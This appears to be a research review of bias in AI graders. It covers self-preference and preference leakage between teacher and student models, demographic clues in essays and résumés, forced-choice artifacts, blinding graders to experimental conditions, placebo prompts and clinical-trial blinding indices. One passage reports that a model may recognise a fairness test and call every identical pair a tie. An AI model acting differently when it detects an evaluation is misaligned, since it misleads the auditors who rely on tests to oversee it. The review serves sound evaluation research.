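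Later evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the outputs that each judge found most familiar, self-preference remained on LiveCodeBench (a ratio of 1.48) but almost vanished on medical conversations (1.03). *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that favour English answers over Chinese ones and found only a modest correlation between perplexity and preference, about −0.3 to −0.4. The judges still favoured English when perplexity was equal.

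A grader can also be biased towards a "student" model trained on its answers, since the student takes on some of its "teacher's" style. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether teachers favour their students. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The teachers then compared the students' answers, two students at a time.

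For each student, the researchers compared its win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both teachers. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, the average is 50%, and 60% is a 20% boost over that average. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the boost was 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with another, but for the students of GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero.

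The boost was smaller when the judge was less closely related to the teacher. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, it was 23.6% when the teachers judged, 8.9% when closely related models from the same companies judged, and 2.8% when older models from those companies judged. The boost grew as the teacher's answers made up a larger share of the student's training data.

When judging, the teachers favoured their own students' answers but could not recognise them. Li and colleagues asked each teacher to identify its student's answers, and accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. However, a small classifier trained on examples identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, where chance is 33%. The answers therefore contained traces of the teacher that the teachers could have responded to when judging.

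Some of those traces were stylistic. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style while keeping the meaning. This cut the boost from 17.5% to 9.0% for the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for those of Llama and Gemini. Removing the formatting had a similar effect, and changing the wording did less. The remaining boost may have come from style that the rewriting missed, or from something in the content that the judges preferred.

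Neutral judges are harder to find when models are trained on other models' answers. A researcher can easily avoid using the models being graded as judges, but companies rarely publish which models' answers they trained on. If Kimi K3's developer trained it on Claude's answers, for example, a Claude judge might favour Kimi even when no Claude model is being graded.

The remaining possible cause is shared belief. A model that is wrong about a drug's maximum dose will write the wrong dose in its answer and will probably accept it when grading. It would do the same with an answer that someone else had written in a completely different style. None of these studies isolates this cause, but Pombal and colleagues found that judges from different model families tended to wrongly pass the same criteria more often than chance would predict. If unrelated models share mistakes, a model very probably shares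 more of them with itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites research in which judges favoured models that behave like them.

The story experiment is some evidence against a general version of this idea. Each model picked the story elements it considered most useful, and a classifier identified the model from its picks 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. If judges simply rewarded their own taste, they should have preferred their own sets, but after the adjustments they didn't. Perhaps the judges scored qualities, such as originality, that differ from what makes a story element useful. Taste in stories is also quite different from a belief about a drug dose.

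The names made very little difference in the medical study. Style probably accounts for part of the bias there, given what happened when Li and colleagues rewrote the students' answers. Shared medical beliefs could account for much of the rest, and if so, no amount of hiding would remove that part.

### When a stated author does change the verdict

In other settings, naming an author changes the verdict a lot. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale of the University of Zurich had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccination mandates and geopolitics. The models rated how far they agreed with each statement. Sometimes the prompt gave no source, and sometimes it falsely attributed the statement to a person of a certain nationality or to another AI model.

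*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, UZH's account of the study, reports over 90% agreement between the models when the prompt gave no source. All four models agreed much less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". This included the Chinese model DeepSeek, whose agreement fell by up to 75% on topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty. Most of the models also agreed slightly less with statements attributed to an AI.

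Labels mattered a lot in the Zurich study and little in the medical study, probably in part because the tasks differed. The Zurich models had to say whether they agreed with a contested opinion, and a speaker's nationality can change how a reader interprets a political statement. The medical judges had to rank eight detailed answers, which contained plenty of other evidence about their quality.

The labels also added different amounts of information. Nothing in an AI-written statement shows that a person from China wrote it, so the judge could get that idea only from the label. A medical answer already reflected its author's style and beliefs, so adding a name gave the judge less new information.

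The studies also measured different things. The Zurich researchers compared verdicts on the same text with and without a source, so they could detect a prejudice that all the models shared. The medical study's rank bias, D, can't detect a shared prejudice, because D would not change if seeing the name "Gemini 3.1 Pro" led every judge to move that answer up one place. The fall of 0.094 positions therefore shows that the names hardly affected self-preference, but they may have changed the rankings in ways common to all the judges.

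A judge may also be unable to identify its own answer from a model name, since models don't always identify themselves by the right name. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* avoided this problem by labelling sets of story elements either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale, whichever model had made them, and the difference was in the same direction for all ten judges.

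The effect was smaller for full research proposals, at about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Judges rated proposals labelled "own" as more novel but slightly less feasible. Software that asks a model to write a draft and then grade "your previous answer" supplies this kind of label, which developers can remove by rewording the prompt.

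## Do essays and résumés reveal the writer's group after names are removed?

Essays and résumés usually still contain clues to the writer's group after the name is removed. How much they reveal depends on the group. In one test, GPT-4o rarely offered a guess about a student's gender from an essay, but nearly always offered one about whether the student was a native speaker. It is harder to establish whether such clues change scores. The effects in controlled tests range from almost nothing to almost two points out of ten, and one large apparent bias came from the design of the test.

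### What a grader can infer from an essay

In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) took 5,592 essays on six topics from a public collection of over 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. They asked GPT-4o to guess each writer's gender and whether English was their first language, and allowed it to answer "uncertain".

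GPT-4o made a guess about the writer's gender on only 4% to 13% of the essays, depending on the topic, and 86% to 96% of those guesses were right. It made a guess about the writer's first language on at least 97% of the essays and was right 75% to 87% of the time.

GPT-4o judged whether writers were native speakers with an average accuracy of 82%, but calling every writer native would have done better, because about 90% of them were. GPT-4o did worse than this rule on five of the six topics. On the sixth, distance learning, a quarter of the writers were non-native, and GPT-4o was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the rule. The essays therefore do contain usable clues to first language, but the accuracy figures for the other topics don't show this.

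In separate sessions, GPT-4o graded the same essays from 1 to 6, and the researchers compared its scores with those of trained human raters. Its average error was 0.21 points larger for non-native speakers than for native speakers when it had correctly identified the writer's first-language group, and 0.04 points smaller when it had not. The errors are distances from the human scores, so they don't show whether GPT-4o marked the essays too high or too low. Gender made little difference to the errors.

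The non-native writers GPT-4o identified correctly were probably those with the most unusual English. Their essays may be harder to grade accurately whether or not the grader forms any view of the writer, so recognising the writers as non-native may not be why GPT-4o graded them differently.

### The same content in a different style

Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the style of a text while keeping its content. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming tasks and 20 essay questions. They made three more versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. An informal algebra answer might begin "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

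Two open models from 2024 graded every version on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompt told them to grade the content and not to take off marks for grammar, style or informal language, but they still took off marks for these when grading essays. The table gives the average number of points an essay lost.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |
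| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |

In mathematics and programming, most of the losses were close to zero. The only statistically clear one was the 0.40 points that Qwen took off for non-native phrasing in mathematics.

A grader can check whether x = 4 regardless of the student's phrasing, but it has to judge an argument through its wording. This probably explains much of the difference between subjects. The mathematics test was also rather insensitive, because both models gave most answers nearly full marks. Part of the loss in essay scores may be legitimate, because rewriting an essay in slang can make it less precise, and it is harder to check that the content survived in an essay than in a sum. Still, a loss of 1.90 points is large for a feature that the model was instructed to ignore.

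### Which lines of a résumé give the writer away

Résumés contain more direct clues than essays do. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 neutral résumés without names, one for each of 100 job descriptions from Singapore. They made 40 variants of each, 4,000 in total, by adding a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Each variant suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. For example, a résumé might mention Tamil, mosque volunteering, building custom PCs or baking pastries.

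The researchers used the F1 score to measure how well language models recovered the intended group. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly assigns others to it. The models scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. Human volunteers did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

To find out which clues mattered, the researchers removed them in stages and tested Gemini 3 Flash. The list of spoken languages was enough to reveal ethnicity, with an F1 score of at least 0.97. When they removed that list too, the score fell to 0.13. Only a combination of weaker clues revealed gender. The gender score was 0.47 with or without languages, then rose to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too.

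An employer might delete the languages too. Tan and colleagues always removed languages last, so their experiment doesn't show whether the other clues could reveal ethnicity on their own. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested this with 620 versions of 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. Every version listed English as the only language. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a section about community involvement, activities and interests, which either contained no ethnic clues or suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background.

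On average, open models still named the intended background 75.7% of the time, so deleting the languages is not enough to hide it. Every model was right every time with explicit clues, but accuracy with the faintest clues ranged from 9% to 69% across models. A test that uses only obvious clues will therefore make all models look equally accurate.

Many people now use a language model to write their résumé, and the model may introduce clues to the applicant's gender by writing differently for a man and a woman. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, gave several models 30 anonymised profiles from a German job-matching service. They paired each profile with 40 different names, changing nothing else, and asked the models to write résumés in German.

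The researchers then deleted the names and merged the masculine and feminine forms of job titles. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies could still tell whether the model had been given a man's or a woman's name. Its accuracy was 83% for résumés by GPT-4o mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, compared with 50% for random guessing. The classifier was much worse at telling whether the name had been German or Turkish, and its accuracy never exceeded 57%.

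The most revealing word was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral German word for a specialist. All three models used it more for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to write "Fachmann", the masculine word. The researchers had merged "Fachmann" with its feminine counterpart "Fachfrau", but this did not hide the applicant's gender, because the women's résumés mostly used "Fachkraft". Applicants can reduce this leakage by leaving their name out of the prompt and adding it afterwards.

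### Do the clues change the outcome?

Leininger and colleagues acknowledge that a screener that can work out someone's ethnicity may still ignore it. Tan and colleagues therefore had 18 models compare each variant with the neutral résumé for the same job. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The average gap between the most and least successful groups was 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian and Malay candidates tended to come last.

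The gap was similar when the models scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100 and the researchers counted how often each group got the top score for a job. Under this rule, a candidate can miss the shortlist by a single point, so even a slight bias matters. Asking the models to explain their decisions raised the gap to about 7 points on average.

Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores. Any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions of a résumé was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. Most of their models also shortlisted every candidate, but this is weak evidence of fairness because the candidates all met the mandatory requirements. The two studies used different models, markers and job markets, so neither gives a general figure for the bias of AI screeners.

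Removing the name can also leave part of a bias in place. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) kept names in and asked five models to estimate salaries. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping work history, education and skills the same across versions. Each model did the task as a regular recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

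The male and female versions had different headings, which gave a man's or a woman's name, title and pronouns. The text also differed, describing men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". The researchers separated the effects of these two differences by swapping headings and descriptions on 300 résumés, using four of the models.

With the description held fixed, a male heading raised the regular recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models. When the models acted as the senior expert, the heading had a clear effect in only one. With the heading held fixed, the male-coded descriptions raised the estimate by 1.0% to 2.9% in all eight combinations of model and role. Deleting the headings would not have changed the effect of the descriptions. Real résumés may differ less clearly by gender, since the researchers deliberately chose stereotyped words.

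### When the test creates the bias

Chen and Xiao also show how comparing résumés can produce a bias that is absent from the models' judgments of merit. They asked nine models to choose between résumés with the same qualifications, and in one set of comparisons the prompt forbade ties. They then divided one group's rate of being chosen by the comparison group's rate to get the selection-rate ratio. In the US, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. With Anglo candidates as the comparison group, the ratio was 0.39.

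The apparently severe discrimination disappeared when the prompt allowed ties. Seven of the nine models then declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons. When they had to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with a completed "additional information" section to those without one. Résumés whose completed section gave no ethnic clues won 65% of the time, slightly more often than those suggesting any particular background, including Anglo.

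An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model rates 95 of 100 pairs equal, and picks the Anglo candidate in three and the other candidate in two. With ties allowed, it picks the two groups almost equally often. Without ties, it must choose in the 95 equal pairs based on something unrelated to merit, such as position or format. If that favours the Anglo candidate in 69 of them, the final count is 72 Anglo candidates to 28 others, and the ratio of others to Anglo candidates is 0.39.

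A ratio obtained this way is poor evidence that a model rates one group lower. It could still reflect real harm, because some employers force the model to choose. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many screening systems have to produce a definite ranking. An employer who uses one should break ties at random instead of using the model's pick.

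Allowing ties can also make a model look fairer than it is. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on decisions about hiring, lending and medical priority. With ties allowed, they found no difference between demographic groups that remained significant after statistical correction. But they found that a model may detect that an obvious comparison is a fairness test and call every pair with identical content a tie. It might not do this with real applicants, whose résumés are never identical.

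Castleman and colleagues reworded one of two equally qualified résumés to make the comparison less obvious. The models did not reliably rate the two as equal. Some favoured Black candidates and women for certain jobs, such as software engineering, so the bias does not always favour the groups people expect.

Researchers can also create a bias by mistake. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks initially showed a racial gap of 0.32 because the two groups had received different applications. After they corrected this, the gap was 0.01.

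The forced-choice problem does not explain the Singapore results, because Tan and colleagues allowed ties. Their models may have tended to pick résumés with a completed extra section, but every group's résumés had one, so this would change how often the variants beat the neutral résumé without favouring Chinese over Malay candidates.

### When a clue is also relevant

A feature that reveals someone's group is called a proxy for it. Some proxies are part of what the grader is supposed to assess, and others are unrelated to it. Castleman and colleagues make this distinction precise by dividing a candidate's attributes into those relevant to a job and those irrelevant to it. A valid screener prefers a candidate who has all of another's relevant attributes and at least one more, and it treats candidates with the same relevant attributes as equal.

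By this standard, a hobby should rarely matter. Almost anyone would object if an accountant was turned down for a job for baking pastries instead of building PCs. Tan and colleagues concede that some activities are less clear, because membership of a robotics club may indicate technical interest. But the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. When the résumés differed only in the language stated, all four models tested chose the Chinese-associated résumé most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

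Grammar is a harder case because errors in an English essay are evidence of the writer's first language and also count toward the score. Correcting them to hide the writer's group would remove part of what the grader has to assess.

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, found a gap that could come from either source. Gayed used a version of Google's Gemma 3, trained on 480 human-graded essays, to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. There were 1,100 essays from each of 11 first languages, and human raters had already placed every essay in a low, medium or high band.

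Within each band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the medium band had the widest average gap, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 for high-band essays and 0.21 for low-band ones. These gaps had a large effect on which band the model assigned to essays near a boundary. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

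The model may have been right to score the German speakers higher. Each band is wide, with the high band covering scores from 4.0 to 5.0. Human raters placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in that band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays may have been better on average even within it. Or the model may penalize too heavily the sentence structures or errors typical of East Asian writers. The exact human scores would help settle this, but the public data contain only the bands.

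If the gap comes entirely from grammar, some people would say it isn't bias, because an English exam is meant to measure English and a writer who makes fewer errors should get a higher mark whatever their first language. Score invariance permits this, since the texts differ in quality. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) explains that US employment law draws a similar line. A practice that seems neutral can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but the employer can defend it by showing that its criteria are related to the job and necessary for the business.

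Others would say that a grader can use a relevant feature unfairly. The grader can give it more weight than the rubric does, for example by letting poor grammar lower the marks for argument as well. The rubric itself may be hard to justify, for example if it takes off marks for grammar in a history exam. Some would go further and object to a gap that comes from unequal schooling, even when the job requires the skill.

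Yu and colleagues try to measure how much of a gap comes from each kind of feature. They built about 60,900 synthetic résumés from US population statistics, had language models score them, and split the effect of gender or race on the score as follows:

total effect = effect through qualifications + effect through proxies + direct effect

Here the qualifications are education and years of experience, and "proxies" means only irrelevant ones, the name and the state where the person lives. The direct effect is whatever qualifications and proxies do not account for. The researchers ran 120 tests with different models, jobs, résumé formats and attributes. In 53, both qualifications and proxies affected the score. In six, the direct effect and the other effects roughly cancelled out, so an employer who compared only the average scores of men and women would have seen no problem.

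The calculation can't determine which features belong in which category. Yu and colleagues call this a normative choice that may vary between countries and jobs. In the salary experiment, for example, calling one candidate a "technical lead" and another a "people manager" may reflect a stereotype, but the two phrases also describe different experience.

Evidence can settle part of the disagreement about grammar. Researchers could check whether a grader deducts more marks for errors typical of Korean speakers than for equally serious errors typical of German speakers. If it does, it is biased even by the standards of someone who thinks grammar should count. The people who set the exam have to decide whether grammar should count at all, and hiding the writer's group doesn't settle that question. Where quality and group are correlated, removing every clue to the group from a text would also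 remove some information about quality.

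## Can a grader be kept from knowing the experimental condition?

Researchers can hide the name of the condition from a grader, but the grader can often work it out from the replies. A new system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot), for example, is meant to change the replies the grader has to read. How much this matters depends on whether the changes that reveal the condition are also the ones the experiment measures.

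### How replies reveal the condition

Replies contain a lot of information about the prompts behind them. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict each piece of text from what comes after it. Given a single reply, the model reconstructs a prompt that would produce a similar reply. A grader in an experiment has an easier task, because it only has to tell a few conditions apart.

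Sometimes a reply repeats part of the prompt. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had models answer questions and then answer again after reading the views of six invented people. In some trials all six made the same false claim, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. On a test of common misconceptions, a classifier estimated the probability that the new answer supported the false claim. The average was 33%, compared with 14% when the model answered again without reading anyone's views.

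A reply can also mention the treatment outright, as when the chatbot brought up a user's support group after being asked for a weekend plan. Length and tone are subtler clues. A prompt that asks for caution will probably produce longer replies with more warnings.

### An invented example

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new system prompt improves its chatbot's advice on home repairs. The prompt tells the chatbot to think through the risks before answering. Researchers ask the chatbot the same 500 questions with and without the prompt. They give the replies random codes, shuffle them and ask a grader to score the advice from 0 to 10.

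The phrase "Here's what could go wrong" appears in 60% of the replies written with the prompt and 2% of those written without it. Suppose the prompt doesn't improve the advice, which deserves an average score of 7 either way. Suppose also that the grader adds half a point whenever it sees the phrase. The average score is then 7 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 7.30 with the prompt and 7 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 7.01 without it. The company finds an improvement of 0.29 points that comes entirely from the phrase.

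The grader can make this mistake without forming any view about the experiment. But if its instructions say that the company is testing a prompt about risks, the grader may also recognise the phrase as a sign of the treatment and expect a better reply. Researchers can make this second problem less likely by leaving the experiment's purpose out of the instructions.

In *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, İşcan (2026) tested instructions that told a coding model to treat each program as a conjecture and try to refute it, following the philosopher Karl Popper. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge scored the outputs from 0 to 20 without being told which condition produced them. The average score was 4.6 with no instructions, 9.1 with only the Popperian headings, and 14.4 with the full instructions.

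İşcan then gave the judge a text that contained Popperian labels but no code or procedure. The text still got 10 out of 20 points for substance, while genuine outputs produced with those labels averaged 14. The judge was also very consistent when it scored the same outputs again, so repeating the grading would not have exposed the problem.

When unit tests decided whether programs worked, Sonnet solved 95.1% of 163 problems without the instructions and 95.7% with them. The improvement the judge reported may still have been real, because the judge scored different tasks and a model that already solves 95% of problems has little room to improve. A much weaker model, which had plenty of room, solved 34.8% of problems at least once in eight attempts without the instructions, and 56.7% with either the full instructions or the headings alone. The detailed procedure, which had added about five points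 to the judge's scores, made no measurable difference to how many problems the weaker model solved.

### When the revealing content is the result

In the home-repair example, the advice is just as good without the revealing phrase, so researchers could delete the phrase and leave everything the grader should be scoring. In other experiments, the content that reveals the condition is the outcome being graded, so researchers can't delete it without losing the result.

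In HUSH-Bench, Xu and colleagues measured how often chatbots bring up a user's sensitive history without being asked. They tested four models, each with no history, with the full history, and with each of three memory systems that retrieve parts of it. The grader, GPT-5.4, received the user's current message, the reply and a rubric, but not the name of the model, the memory condition or the retrieval method.

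The grader scored each reply from 0 to 100 for its use of the history. Average scores were close to zero when the models had no access to the history. With access, they ranged from 9 to 27 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 51 to 83 for the other three models. A mention of the user's past hospital stay reveals the condition, but the grader has to count it because it is a use of the history.

To check these scores, Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade all 48,000 replies again with the same instructions. The two graders' averages for the 20 combinations of model and condition never differed by more than 5.8 points, and both graders gave higher scores with memory in all 16 comparisons. Two people also scored 600 replies without seeing the labels, and the human and automatic scores were within 10 points of each other in 92.1% of comparisons.

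This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one grader's quirks. It is much weaker evidence that the grading was blind, because both graders read the same revealing replies and could share a bias.

Hiding the label can still help with borderline replies. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to "take it easy after everything". This may allude to a hospital stay in the history, or it may be a kind remark. A grader told that the chatbot had the history may be more likely to read it as an allusion. The HUSH-Bench instructions probably weaken this protection a little, because they mention that there are memory conditions and that a reply written without memory "should usually score 0". A grader that guesses the condition then has a score to expect.

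Many traces of the condition are partly incidental and partly relevant to the grade. If the new prompt makes the repair chatbot warn people to switch off the power before touching a socket, the warning reveals the condition and also makes the advice better. Researchers can delete the stock phrase that introduces the warning, but they can't delete the warning itself without making the advice worse.

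### Grading the same replies twice

Researchers can test whether a piece of information affects a grader by having the grader score the same replies with and without that information, as the Zurich researchers did with stated authors.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, used a blind judge in a study of models that answer questions about images. Each image came with a sentence that was true, false or irrelevant. For example, an image might show someone putting salt in coffee while the sentence described sugar. The blind judge saw only the question, the correct answer and the model's answer. The original judge also saw the sentence and a label identifying its type.

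Over 1,799 answers, the blind judge's scores averaged 0.8 percentage points lower. The study's main result was a much larger difference. With false sentences and unusual images, GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% when it saw the image and sentence together, and 84.2% when it first described the image without seeing the sentence.

The two judges agreed on 90.2% of the answers overall, but on only 85.7% when the sentence was false, compared with 92.5% for both true and irrelevant sentences. The average difference between their scores was small because the changes mostly cancelled out. If every disagreement were worth a full mark, the blind judge would have lowered about 5.3% of the scores and raised about 4.5%. The average difference would also be 0.8 points if the blind judge scored answers 2.4 points lower after false sentences and the same after the others, and that bias would affect comparisons between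 conditions.

Some of the disagreements may be the blind judge's mistakes. Human labels matched the original judge's on 99.5% of 200 GPT-5.1 answers given after false sentences. One of the researchers reviewed 719 of the original judge's decisions and accepted all but one, although seeing the judge's mark first may have made it easier to agree.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, removed a different kind of information, an expected score, from the prompt for their AI judges. Nine models described short animations in which triangles appear to coax or tease each other, and three judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. The expected score was based on the average for human participants. Including it had made the study partly circular, because the study compared the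 models' scores with that same average.

The researchers removed the expected score and had the judges grade the same descriptions again. The models' average fell from 2.46 to 2.31 when the animation frames were numbered, and from 2.33 to 2.25 when they were not. Typical adults average 4.3, so the conclusion that models see less intention than people do still holds. Showing the judges the expected score had made the gap look slightly smaller than it was.

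This comparison shows the effect of one number in the prompt, but not the effect of hiding the condition from the judge, because both versions of the prompt said which kind of animation the model had watched and what happened in it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) separates such pieces of information better. Its judges score answers with no background information, then with a note that the answer is a revision, and then with an earlier score and attempt number as well.

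Relying on a single judge can also mislead. Guerra and colleagues had six judges rate the same answers with and without seeing the views that the answering model had read. Seeing the views tended to raise one judge's ratings when all the views were correct and lower them when all were wrong. Four other judges showed the opposite pattern, and the sixth hardly changed on the test that all six judges took. Averaging the judges' ratings could hide these effects, so Guerra and colleagues recommend reporting both blind and informed ratings for each judge separately.

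All these comparisons are limited because the blind judge still reads the revealing reply. If adding a label doesn't change the scores, the judge may be ignoring the condition, or it may have already worked it out. In the home-repair example, telling the grader which replies came from the new prompt might not change the scores, because the grader had already added half a point for the phrase. Both gradings would then contain the same 0.29-point error.

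### What a blind grader still needs

Withholding more information from a grader can make it less accurate. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) includes tests in which a blind judge sees a worked solution to a mathematics problem but not the problem. Such a judge could catch an arithmetic error but would have trouble noticing that the solution answers the wrong question.

The most useful information to leave visible to a blinded grader is often an answer key, which is the same in every condition and so doesn't reveal the treatment. Guerra and colleagues had judges use a five-point scale to rate answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. On average, the right answers scored 1.59 points higher than the wrong ones when the judges had no key, and 3.30 points higher when they had one.

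Keeping a grader from knowing the condition is harder when the requirements differ between conditions. If the treatment tells a chatbot to reply in under 100 words, a grader needs to know the limit to check whether the chatbot obeyed it, but knowing the limit reveals the condition. One solution is to use two graders, one that sees the instructions and checks whether the reply followed them, and another that scores the reply's quality without seeing the instructions.

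### Placebo prompts

In a drug trial, the control group often takes a placebo, a pill that looks like the real one but has no active ingredient. Similarly, a placebo prompt omits the part of the treatment being tested. If it still leaves similar traces in the replies, it can keep a grader from knowing which condition each reply came from.

The company could tell the control chatbot to include a section called "Here's what could go wrong", without telling it to think through the risks first. If the phrase then appears in 60% of the replies in both conditions, both averages are 7.30 and the false improvement disappears. The grader still rewards the phrase, but equally in both conditions.

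The section heading might also lead the control chatbot to address risks, which could improve its advice. The experiment would then measure only what the rest of the new prompt adds, so it helps to keep a third condition with no added prompt, as İşcan did in the Popper experiment. That experiment also had two kinds of placebo. One used only the headings, which share some of the treatment's vocabulary, so its outputs are more likely to resemble the treatment's. The other gave general programming advice of the same length as the full instructions, which controls for prompt length, but a grader could still recognise the treatment by its Popperian terms.

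A placebo can also have an effect of its own. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) tested published instructions for tasks such as news writing, using placebos that gave general advice on the same activity but left out the rules being graded. The news-writing placebo still changed how one model followed those rules. For example, the model used the word "over" in 15 of 43 news briefs with the placebo and in 1 without it. The paper concludes that a placebo that can't help has to come from an unrelated activity.

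*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) used guidance about office supplies as a placebo for models working on data-science tasks. The models passed 66.9% of the tasks with this placebo, 67.5% with real data-science guidance of similar length, and 68.3% with no guidance. The real guidance showed no clear benefit.

An unrelated placebo is less likely to affect the quality of the work, but also less likely to leave the same traces as the treatment. If a grader were reading the data scientists' reports, a placebo of advice about staplers would do little to hide which reports were written with the data-science guidance. A placebo on the same subject hides the condition better but may improve the work. Researchers have to judge which problem would damage their experiment more.

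So far, researchers have mostly used placebo prompts to find out which part of a prompt helps, not to blind a grader. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) had small coding models retry 40 tasks they had been failing. The prompt contained either information about their errors or text with the same layout and no useful content. The models solved 10 tasks with the real information and 12 with the placebo. Automated tests checked the solutions, so the phrasing of the output could not affect the result. If a language model were grading, researchers would also need to check that it couldn't tell the placebo replies from the treated ones, for instance by asking it to guess.

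## How can leakage be measured, and what do the tests prove?

The simplest way to measure leakage is to have someone guess the hidden attribute and count the right answers. Clinical trial researchers have long done this with patients and assessors, and most of the problems they found in interpreting guesses also apply to AI graders. A guessing test shows how much information a particular guesser can get from a text. To learn whether that information changes the scores, researchers need a different test that changes the cue and keeps everything else the same.

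### The guessing test in clinical trials

In clinical trials, researchers ask each patient or assessor which treatment they believe the patient received, and usually accept "don't know" as an answer. Two common indices turn the answers into a number.

The James index, from 1996, compares the guesses with what chance would produce and runs from 0 to 1. An answer of "don't know" counts most towards successful blinding, a wrong guess counts half as much, and a right guess doesn't count. The index is 0 if everyone guesses right, about 0.5 if everyone guesses at random, and 1 if everyone says "don't know".

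The Bang index, from 2004, gives a separate number for each arm, meaning each group of patients who received the same treatment:

Bang index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

If 60 of 100 people in a trial arm guess right, 20 guess wrong and 20 say "don't know", the Bang index is (60 − 20) / 100 = 0.40. It runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing gives 0. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) lists the usual rules of thumb and calls them ad hoc. By these rules, blinding passes if the James index is above 0.5, or if the Bang index is within 0.2 (or, less strictly, 0.3) of zero.

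The James and Bang indices can both indicate successful blinding in a trial that leaks. In one hypothetical trial, 15 people in each arm guess their treatment correctly and the other 85 say "don't know". The James index is 0.85 and the Bang index is 0.15 in each arm, values that count as successful blinding. Yet the chance of getting all 30 guesses right by luck is about one in a billion.

How often people answer "don't know" depends partly on how somebody asks the question. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, describe a trial in which 29% of patients answered "don't know" at one site and 72% at another. They would make everyone guess. That seems right for AI graders too, since GPT-4o seldom guessed a student's gender but was usually correct when it did.

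A test can also mislead when the guesser nearly always gives the same answer. In an acupuncture trial that both papers discuss, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed that they had, but 19 of the 21 who received sham acupuncture also thought theirs was real. The Bang index for the real-acupuncture arm is 1, which on its own would suggest that blinding failed completely. Petroff and colleagues propose an index that subtracts the rate of "real" guesses in the sham arm from the rate in the real arm, which here gives 100% − 90%, or about 0.10. A model that attributes almost every text to GPT would likewise be right about almost every GPT text, so a researcher also has to look at its guesses about the other texts.

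### When a right guess comes from the result

A patient whose pain disappears may conclude, often correctly, that they received the real drug, even though nobody leaked anything. In *Assessing Blinding in Clinical Trials*, Arandjelović discusses this objection to asking patients at the end of a trial which treatment they think they received. Petroff and colleagues would ask early, before the treatment has had time to work but after any leak is likely to have happened. Arandjelović doubts that this usually works, because patients may not yet have encountered whatever would unblind them.

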